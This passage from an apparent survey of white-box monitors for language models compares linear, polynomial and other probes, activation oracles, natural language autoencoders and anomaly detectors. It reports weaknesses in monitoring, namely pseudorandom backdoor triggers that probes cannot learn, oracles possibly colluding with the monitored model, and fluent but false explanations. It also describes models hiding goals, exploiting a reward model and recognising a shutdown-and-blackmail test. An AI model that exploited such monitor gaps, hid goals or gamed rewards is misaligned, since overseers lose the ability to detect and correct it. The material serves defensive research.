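Linear probes can sometimes detect a property that depends on whether two other things match. Lampinen and colleagues' direction for factual answers seems to be an example. Whether an answer was right depended on whether "Yes" or "No" matched the fact, and a linear probe could still detect it. But in the Othello model, linear probes couldn't detect a disc's colour, which depends on both whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is.

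The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses why models might represent these combinations of features linearly. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A combination may be useful to the model, or its representation may be a side effect of some other computation. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about a million for twenty features, so a developer can't assume that a model has a direction for the one that matters.

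### Polynomials with optional terms

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with products of the activation's entries. Their truncated polynomial classifier has the score

s = b + w·x + T₂ + T₃ + … + Tₙ

where b + w·x is an ordinary linear probe and each further term is

Tₖ = λ₁(u₁·x)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·x)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·x)ᵏ

Each degree k has its own 64 directions u and weights λ. In the belief example, a single squared term is enough to separate mismatches from matches. With b = −2, w = 0, u = (1, −1) and λ = 1, the score is (x₁ − x₂)² − 2, which is 2 for mismatches and −2 for matches.

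Using powers of 64 projections saves memory. Gemma 3 27B's activations have 5,376 entries, so a separate weight for every pair of entries would require about 29 million weights for the second degree alone. The 64 projections require about 344,000.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one term at a time. They fit the linear probe and freeze it, then train the second-degree term, T₂, to improve the combined score, freeze that term, and continue up to the fifth degree, so the score is a usable classifier after every term. When they trained all the terms together, the polynomial was unreliable if its later terms were dropped.

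This makes a cascade possible within a single probe. After each term, the system applies the sigmoid to the score so far and stops if the result is close enough to 0 or 1, say below 0.1 or above 0.9. A prompt with a linear score of 4 has a sigmoid of 0.98, so the system flags it at once. A prompt with a linear score of 0.5 has a sigmoid of 0.62, so the system adds T₂. If T₂ is 2, the score rises to 2.5 and the sigmoid to 0.92, so the system stops. With suitable limits, the cascade often did about as well as the full polynomial while using little more computation than the linear probe.

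The saved computation matters little, though, because running every term on every token would add almost nothing. The full polynomial has 1.4 million weights, while Gemma 3 27B performs about 27 billion multiplications per token. And as in other cascades, the later terms can't correct a confident mistake by the linear probe.

### Results on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many designed to get around safeguards. Each probe's input was the average activation over a prompt. The table gives F1 scores on about 1,700 test prompts. The bilinear probe uses only squared terms, and the multilayer probe has about as many weights as the polynomial probe.

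| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Multilayer | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, and it beat the multilayer probe by less than a point on every model. All the probes scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on held-out training data, so the change of data affected scores far more than the choice of probe did.

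Choosing a better layer can help as much as using a more flexible probe. The Llama result comes from layer 16. At layer 12, where probes also did better on held-out training data, a linear probe scored 84.62, slightly more than the polynomial probe at layer 16. The polynomial probe scored 84.78 at layer 12, only 0.16 more than the linear probe.

For some kinds of harm, the gap between the probes is larger than these averages. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe for prompts about individuals' private information and for prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. These are the largest gains among many categories, so chance may account for part of them.

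The polynomial probe had its clearest advantage on ToxicChat, a collection the probes hadn't trained on. The linear probe on Gemma caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones, while the polynomial caught 82.2% and flagged 8.0%. Changing the linear probe's threshold couldn't have improved both rates. On a third collection, from OpenAI, the polynomial caught 90.0% of harmful texts and the linear probe caught 85.4%, but both flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The errors arise partly because the collections define harm differently. For example, the polynomial flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat counts as harmless.

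Oldfield and colleagues consider the polynomial easier to interpret than a multilayer probe, because a developer can calculate how much each pair of entries contributes to a score. In their example, a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb scored 18.11 with terms up to the second degree, and the pairs that raised the score most contributed 0.005 each. They acknowledge that an explanation spread over so many pairs is exact but hard for a person to use.

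Nonlinear probes also had little advantage over linear ones when used to train a model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared linear probes with sets of 16 nonlinear ones for training a model against harmful or dishonest answers. The trade-off between reducing harm and preserving the model's other abilities was similar for both. This comparison doesn't directly measure how well the probes would work as monitors.

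Nonlinear probes also vary more between training runs, because a multilayer probe depends on its random starting weights, while logistic regression on a fixed set of activations produces essentially the same linear probe every time. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starts, partly because their nonlinear probes varied so much. Picking the start with the best validation result lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical start.

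### Why polynomials in particular?

A probe can be nonlinear in many ways. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives one form from the fact that a model's outputs don't determine the coordinates of its activations.

Suppose two models give every token the same score on every input, and their last-layer activations have the same number of entries, d. Each token's score is a weighted sum of these entries. If d of the tokens have linearly independent weights, their scores determine the activation completely. We can therefore convert the first model's activation into d scores, and those scores into the second model's activation. Both steps are linear, so some invertible matrix A turns one model's activations into the other's. If the models also add a constant to each token's score, the map can include a shift:

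x′ = Ax + c

This is called an affine map. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should be stable under such maps, meaning that if one probe in the family can detect a concept from x, another should be able to detect it from x′. Linear probes are stable in this sense because a weighted sum of x is also a weighted sum of x′ plus a constant. Polynom
ial probes of degree two are also stable.

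A probe that can use only a few chosen products of coordinates may be unable to express the same quantity after a change of coordinates. For example, if a probe can use x₁x₂ but no squares, rotating the activation space by 45 degrees turns x₁x₂ into (y₁² − y₂²)/2, which the probe can't express. In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, a probe limited to 50 products failed completely after a change of coordinates, while a full degree-two polynomial could be converted to the new coordinates almost without error.

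Their main theorem covers families in which every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. For linear probes, the list contains the entries of x and the constant 1. If such a family is continuous and stable under all invertible affine maps, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. (The only other possibility is a family whose single probe always gives zero.)

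The theorem excludes multilayer probes because their hidden sums are learned rather than taken from a fixed list. For the same reason, it excludes polynomials with a limited number of projections, including the probes that work best in Lee and Kondor's experiments. It doesn't show that multilayer probes are unstable, since a change of coordinates only changes the weights and constants in their first layer. The theorem is therefore a reason to consider polynomials, but it doesn't prove that they make better monitors. The argument about coordinates applies only to the last layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have other symmetries.

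### Relations between two tokens

Lee and Kondor tested their probes on grammatical agreement, where a subject and a verb match if both are singular or both are plural. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on three small Pythia models and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair of words. A second probe predicted from these scores whether the words agreed. The table gives the second probe's AUROC.

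| Model | Linear | All products and squares | One product of two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single product scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear probe. The more flexible probe in the middle column did worse on new examples because it overfitted. It had 1,830 features to weight and only 4,000 training pairs, on which its AUROC was at least 0.995.

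The words in each subject and verb pair came from different sentences, so the probes couldn't recognise the sentence. But the model had also never processed the two words together, so it couldn't have computed whether they agreed. The experiment therefore shows that a probe needs a product when the model hasn't combined the concepts, but not how often that happens in ordinary text.

Lee and Kondor ran a similar test closer to safety monitoring. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, each with a strict and a permissive system prompt. They counted an answer to a harmful prompt or a refusal of a harmless one as an error. One linear probe scored the risk of the prompt and another scored whether the response was a refusal, each with an AUROC above 0.99. A linear combination of the two scores detected errors with an AUROC of 0.906, and a product-based combination reached 0.976.

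The linear combination probably did well because one kind of error was more common. The score "risk minus refusal", for example, is high for harmful answers, low for needless refusals and in between for correct behaviour. If 90% of errors were harmful answers, it would have an AUROC of about 0.9 even if it ranked every needless refusal last. A developer who only wants to catch harmful answers doesn't need to multiply the two scores, because those answers all combine high risk with low refusal and a linear score can separate them from the rest.

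### Moving monitors from Qwen to Mistral

If different models' activations are related by roughly affine maps, a linear probe for one model should work on another after conversion. Lee and Kondor tested this with 11 linear probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the same unlabeled texts through Qwen and other models, including Mistral-7B, and fitted a linear map between the activations. The map covered only the directions that at least one of the probes could detect. The converted probes remain linear, unlike Bakker and Louizos's angle-based probes.

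The table gives AUROC. For comparison, the last column shows a classifier that counts words and two-word phrases and was trained with labels.

| Concept | Original, Qwen-7B | Moved to Qwen-3B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.834 |
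| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.874 |

Most probes lost little accuracy when moved to Mistral, but the one for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) lost most of its accuracy. Word counts were more accurate than the moved probes for jailbreaking and moderation. Every jailbreaking prompt in the test set contained at least one of 50 telltale words, so even the original probe's high score may be partly due to vocabulary.

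Part of the jailbreaking probe's direction may have been specific to Qwen. Lee and Kondor kept only the part that could be built by combining the other ten probes' directions, which made up about 17% of the original direction's squared length. The probe's AUROC on Mistral then rose from 0.669 to 0.922.

The texts used to fit the map also have to cover the concepts the probes detect, but they don't need labels. When the map was fitted only on film reviews, the sentiment probe still transferred well to Qwen-3B (0.966), but the toxicity probe fell to 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe to 0.523.

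A probe for a new concept is harder to move if its direction overlaps little with those of the existing probes. A developer can measure this overlap in advance without labels, and Lee and Kondor propose rejecting a probe when the overlap is too small. But a map of the whole activation successfully moved some probes with little overlap. For privacy violations, it gave an AUROC of 0.929 on Mistral, compared with 0.677 for the restricted map. A small overlap therefore doesn't prove that a moved probe will fail, but it is a reason to collect labeled test examples.

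### Does it matter if the probe learns the task itself?

A common objection to nonlinear probes is that a flexible probe may learn to do a task itself instead of reading what the model represents. A large enough network attached to the first layer could learn to classify requests from the words alone, and its success would not be evidence about what the later layers compute. Lee and Kondor give this as a reason to keep probes simple. Oldfield and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to judge a probe's accuracy together with its complexity.

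The objection is serious when the goal is to interpret a model. In the agreement experiment, the successful probe computed a relation between words that the model never processed together. Pythia does represent whether each word is singular or plural, but the probe's success doesn't show that it represents whether those pairs agree.

A monitor's accuracy in use matters more than whether the monitor or the model does the computation. A text monitor does the whole task itself, and this isn't considered a flaw. But a probe that mostly recomputes the answer from the words loses the main advantage of reading activations, which is access to what the model has already computed. It will probably need more training examples, and a text classifier might learn the same thing. The probe also doesn't rely on a consistent mechanism in the model, which Smith and colleagues consider necessary for generalisation.

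*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that making probes more flexible can't solve the hardest cases. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a trigger is present, and the rule for recognising the trigger is a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. A multilayer probe could represent this rule, but under standard cryptographic assumptions it couldn't learn it from a feasible number of examples. Even if it memorised the training cases, it would do no better than chance on new ones. If the trigger is simpler, nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail, according to the paper.

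The argument may also understate what probes can detect in models that act on the trigger. Such a model has to compute whether the trigger is present, so a probe on a later activation might detect the result without learning the rule. If the model stores the result along a direction, a linear probe would be enough.

A developer can check whether a nonlinear probe's extra flexibility is worthwhile by training it and a linear probe on the same examples, then comparing them on data from another source. For Qwen3-30B, Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on held-out training data and by 0.04 on the test prompts.

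## How do other white-box detectors compare?

Almost every alternative to a linear probe takes more compute to run, and several are better suited to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders haven't made probes consistently more accurate. Language models that describe activations in words can help researchers who don't know in advance what to look for, but they are too slow and too often wrong to check every token. Detectors based on a known mechanism inside the model stay more accurate when the data changes, but researchers have used them to predict whether answers are correct rather than to detect harm.

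### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions back together:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and f is a list of numbers called latents, one for each direction in the dictionary. The columns of W₂ are these directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training needs no labels and makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the latents at zero.

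An SAE relies on the assumption that concepts are directions, since its decoder can only add up multiples of fixed vectors. The encoder computes each latent as a weighted sum plus a constant, so a latent is essentially a linear probe with a cut-off at zero, except that nobody trained it for a particular concept. A concept that the model represents as a circle, such as the days of the week, would need several latents.

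SAEs could still help with confounds. In the earlier invented example, a probe learned to detect instructions because all the harmful training texts were instructions. An SAE might have one latent for instructions and another for harmful content. A developer could look at the texts that activate each latent, discard the instruction latent and build the probe on the harmful-content latent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Each probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. Because the latents are cut off at zero, such a probe isn't strictly linear. It works like a multilayer probe whose first layer was learned without labels.

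The researchers compared two developers, one who could choose among five standard methods and one who could also choose SAE probes. For each task, both developers picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, and the researchers then scored it on separate test data. Choosing on validation data prevents SAEs from winning by luck, because the SAE probe that scores best on the test set, out of many, will look better than it really is.

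With plenty of balanced training data from Gemma-2-9B, the second developer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. On average, SAE probes had no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with changed test data, such as texts in another language, ordinary logistic regression often generalised better.

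Discarding suspicious latents had mixed results. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, putting one for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Using only the top latent raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, but the researchers concluded that the probe for a third task needed all eight. SAEs helped them find confounds and labeling errors in the datasets, though simpler methods found similar problems. Google DeepMind also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025.

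SAE probes can take fairly little compute to run. For an activation with 4,096 entries, an encoder with 16,384 latents takes about 67 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. But a probe that uses 16 latents usually has to compute only those 16, which takes about 66,000 multiplications. Some SAEs keep only the latents with the highest values, so they have to compute all 16,384 first. Training the SAE takes more compute than running the probe.

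### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. A developer can ask, for example, whether a statement is true or what information a model is withholding.

In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the question follows a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds one activation to the vector at each placeholder:

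h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector, v is the activation from the monitored model, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same effect. An oracle therefore can't use information that only the length carries, whereas a linear probe can, because its score depends on length as well as direction.

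The oracle doesn't assume that concepts are directions, since the activation passes through the rest of a language model. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes/no classification questions, and predictions of the tokens before or after an activation. A developer can ask it about another concept without collecting new labels.

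In one test, the monitored models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, models followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers didn't test linear probes on these tasks, which wouldn't suit probes well because a probe can only recognise concepts it was trained on.

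Oracles have no clear advantage on narrower tasks where a probe can be trained. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles given further training on specific tasks consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes.

Oracles also need a threshold on their scores, because a developer who uses only their written answers can miss most of the signal. On a test for sycophancy, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No". But when they compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83.

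An oracle can give a good answer without reading anything beyond the text. An activation contains a lot of information about the words before it, so the oracle can reconstruct those words and answer from them, which researchers call text inversion. This adds little for a developer who can already give the text to a text monitor.

Karvonen and colleagues also note that their oracle often guesses when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling ten answers to each question. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of the ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left only 19.4% of the cases. This method suits an auditor, who can look elsewhere when the samples disagree, better than a monitor, which has to classify every text.

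*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Linear probes could still tell apart models that were hiding different words, even when they answered off-topic prompts. An oracle's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

Training an oracle took a modest 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B, but running one takes a lot of compute because every question requires running another language model. Partly for this reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues used an oracle only to recheck their models' denials of hidden goals. They also worried that an oracle might collude with the monitored model, since the two are so similar internally.

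### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question, so the developer doesn't have to know what to ask, as they would with an oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

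An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes an explanation z, and the reconstructor takes only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

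Both models start as copies of the monitored model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being explained. The verbalizer initially writes nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of texts, framed as what a model might be thinking about, and trained both models on them. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80% by rewarding the verbalizer for explanations that led to good reconstructions.

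A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no concept labels and doesn't assume that concepts are directions, so it might find information that linear probes miss. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Chalnev found linear probes classified the same activations better than an NLA did.

NLAs are too slow for continuous monitoring. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer requires a model as large as the monitored one to generate 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs for the reinforcement learning alone.

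### How an explanation can be fluent and wrong

The training objective rewards explanations that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer describes every text about Korean history as being about fishing in Portugal, and every bread recipe as being about lighthouses. The reconstructor can learn this code and reproduce both kinds of activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument: a good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that it is a faithful description.

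*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post, shows that this can happen in practice. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from summaries Claude was told to make false. Claude then checked the claims in the NLAs' explanations against the original texts.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Accuracy of claims before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after it |
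|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although nearly all of the second one's claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the first one less accurate. One possible reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each explanation. Even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes the end of the text, explained 67% of the variance.

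These NLAs used a small model and little training data. The post reports better results for Anthropic's NLA on Claude Opus 4.6. That NLA's claims were right 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. It explained only 61% of the variance, so a better reconstruction doesn't mean a more accurate explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. They could check only claims about the text, and an explanation's claims about what the model is planning or believes may have a different error rate.

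Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, an explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. This supports the claim about the plan, but each claim needs a separate experiment.

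Denamganaï tested whether explanations can be used to distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. He used the NLA's reconstructor as the judge and gave it the real activation for comparison. A human monitor couldn't use the activation this way. The reconstructor ranked the true account above accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed in a single claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

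This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because a harmless case and a harmful one may differ by only one claim. An explanation could be right that a conversation is about a pathogen but wrong about whether the user wants to treat it or spread it. Denamganaï tested only one NLA, and only on claims that could be judged true or false from the text itself.

Several groups are trying to make the explanations more reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) replace the reconstructor's single guess with a model of the range of activations that would fit an explanation, which they use to train the verbalizer. They report that this limits the growth of false claims during training. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the original text from an activation and have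 a separate model answer questions about it. The reconstructed text is easy to inspect, but the method is text inversion by design. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges explanations claim by claim and also reads the activation with a newly trained linear probe.

### Unspoken suspicions and hidden goals

NLAs have been most useful for finding things that a model represents but doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but one NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

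Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured this on 16 evaluations. They explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a language model found signs of it in any of the 50 explanations. On 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. On seven of those 10, the evaluated model never mentioned a test in its written output.

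For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise level. But with 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of awareness.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect those beliefs. Making prompts more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although some differences were within the noise. They also computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that mentions testing and a matched one that doesn't. Adding this direction to the activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

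These results suggest that the NLA is detecting something related to evaluation awareness, but it could be partly responding to format. Rewriting an exam question as a message from a chemist makes it more realistic, but also makes it look less like an exam. Earlier probes for evaluation awareness responded mostly to benchmark format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this by not counting explanations that only describe a task's format.

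The steering result also suggests that evaluation awareness has at least a partly linear representation. The researchers acknowledge that linear probes might detect it too, but they report no direct comparison. A probe trained on the same pairs of prompts would be an obvious candidate, and could check every token instead of 50.

NLAs have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know which concept to look for. In another experiment, language model agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the model that scores answers during training. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with an NLA found the cause in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while agents with SAEs and agents that only talked to the model almost never did. The agents with SAEs found features for individual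 habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

The 12% is low, but an auditor can repeat an investigation many times and check each hypothesis. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers confirmed this hypothesis when they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

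### Detectors based on known mechanisms

A probe can learn any feature that predicts its labels, including one that the model doesn't use. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from features known to affect the model's output and uses them to predict whether its answers are correct.

In one of their tasks, a model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. It can do this by working out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find the part of the activation that holds each of these intermediate results, the researchers swap a candidate part between two questions and check whether the answer changes as expected. Suppose the activation is (5, 2) for one question and (1, −2) for another, and the second entry records whether the price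 is above the lower limit. Swapping only this entry turns the first activation into (5, −2). The model should now answer the first question as if the price were on the other side of the lower limit.

The method assumes that each intermediate result occupies a linear subspace, which may have more than one dimension. Once the researchers have found it, their main detector, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

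1. Copy the intermediate result from the new question's activation.
2. Insert it into the activations for several questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Count how often the model's output matches what the mechanism predicts.

If nine of ten outputs match, the score is 0.9. A high score suggests that the model is solving the new question in its usual way and that its answer is probably right. The detector needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare.

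Huang and colleagues tested their detectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after changing the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answers. The table gives AUROC for four of the ten changes.

| Change | Linear probe, last token of the prompt | Linear probe, causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price task, different currency | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Task about names, different language | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
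| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, prompt reworded | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The middle column shows an ordinary linear probe that reads the activation where the model computes the relevant result. Moving the probe there raised its average AUROC across the ten changes from 0.71 to 0.78. On unchanged questions, the two locations differed by only about 0.02, so a developer who compared them only on those questions would have had little reason to choose the better one.

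Huang and colleagues found many features that predicted whether a model's answers to familiar questions were correct. The few that still worked on changed questions were the same ones that affected the model's answers. This supports Smith and colleagues' argument that a detector should generalise better if it relies on a consistent mechanism.

The method would be difficult to apply to harm. Huang and colleagues could write down how a model should compare prices, but nobody has a similar description of how a model comes to deceive a user. On multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, where they knew only part of the mechanism, their methods did no better than the model's own confidence when the questions were unchanged. Counterfactual simulation is also slow, because inserting the result into ten other questions requires running the model ten more times. A faster version called value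 probing applies a linear classifier to the intermediate result and uses the classifier's confidence as the score, but it was usually less accurate.

### Distance from normal

An anomaly detector learns what normal activations look like and flags any that are far from normal. It needs only harmless examples, so it could in principle detect a kind of harm that nobody has anticipated.

A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes into account how much activations normally vary in each direction:

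D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average normal activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. Then (10, 0) has D² = 1 and (0, 5) has D² = 25. The second activation is closer to the average in straight-line distance but much more unusual.

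D² is a polynomial of degree two in the activation's entries, like some of the probes in the previous section. It doesn't assume that harm has a direction, so it is much less sensitive when harm does have one. Suppose normal activations have 4,096 entries and follow a Gaussian distribution. D² then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If harmful activations are shifted by five standard deviations along one direction, their average D² is only 25 higher.

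| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe that reads the right direction | over 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all 4,096 dimensions | about 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance, 50 dimensions that include the right one | about 0.93 |

The distance adds up ordinary variation from thousands of irrelevant directions, which hides the one that matters. Reducing the number of dimensions helps only if the developer keeps the right ones, which is hard to ensure without harmful examples. The calculation is idealised, since real activations don't follow a normal distribution and harm may affect many directions at once, in which case an anomaly detector would do better.

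The other problem is that most unusual texts are harmless. A message in a rare language or a new file format may be far from the training data, while a request for help with a weapon may resemble ordinary chemistry. Because harmful exchanges are rare, most alarms could be false even if only a small share of harmless exchanges are unusual. An anomaly score seems better for choosing which texts to inspect more closely than for blocking answers.

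For activations with 4,096 entries, computing the distance takes about 17 million multiplications per token, or roughly 0.2% of the work of running a model with 8 billion parameters. Estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes a lot of data because it has about 8.4 million distinct values. With fewer than 4,097 harmless activations, Σ has no inverse and the formula can't be used.

### Retraining the last layers

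A classifier can also share most of its computation with the monitored model. The developer copies the model's last few layers, trains the copy to detect harm, and feeds it activations the original model has already computed. The original layers still produce the answer, so the monitoring doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Kramár and colleagues credit Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic with proposing this general approach in 2025. A classifier that needs little compute reuses the model's frozen internal features, so a second language model doesn't have to process the whole text.

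This design lies between a linear probe, where the developer retrains no layers and only adds a weighted sum at the end, and a text monitor with the same architecture as the monitored model, where the developer retrains every layer. Jiao and Anderson's fully fine-tuned models beat their plain linear probes by about four points, which is a rough estimate of how much retraining could gain in that setting.

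The retrained layers are nonlinear, so the concept doesn't have to be a direction in the shared activations. They also contain attention blocks, which can learn to combine evidence from different tokens. Like a probe, the classifier needs labeled examples of harmful and harmless texts. It has many more parameters to learn than a probe, so it is more likely to overfit a small dataset.

The compute this takes depends on how many layers the developer retrains. In a model with 8 billion parameters spread evenly over 32 layers, the last two layers hold about 500 million. Running a second copy of them takes about a billion operations per token, compared with about 8,000 for a linear probe and 8 billion for a separate text monitor with 4 billion parameters. This might be little enough compute to run the classifier on all traffic, or it could run only on traffic that a linear probe flags.

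### Monitoring or auditing

A detector for continuous monitoring has to use little enough compute to run on every exchange and be reliable enough to set off an alarm by itself or start a cascade. An audit can use slower and less accurate methods, because researchers examine fewer texts and can check what they find.

| Method | Assumes concepts are directions? | Labels needed | Cost in use | Best suited to |
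|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Harmful and harmless examples | Lowest | Continuous monitoring |
| SAE probe | Yes | None for the SAE, both classes for the probe | Low, after expensive training | Audits of data and probes; possible for monitoring |
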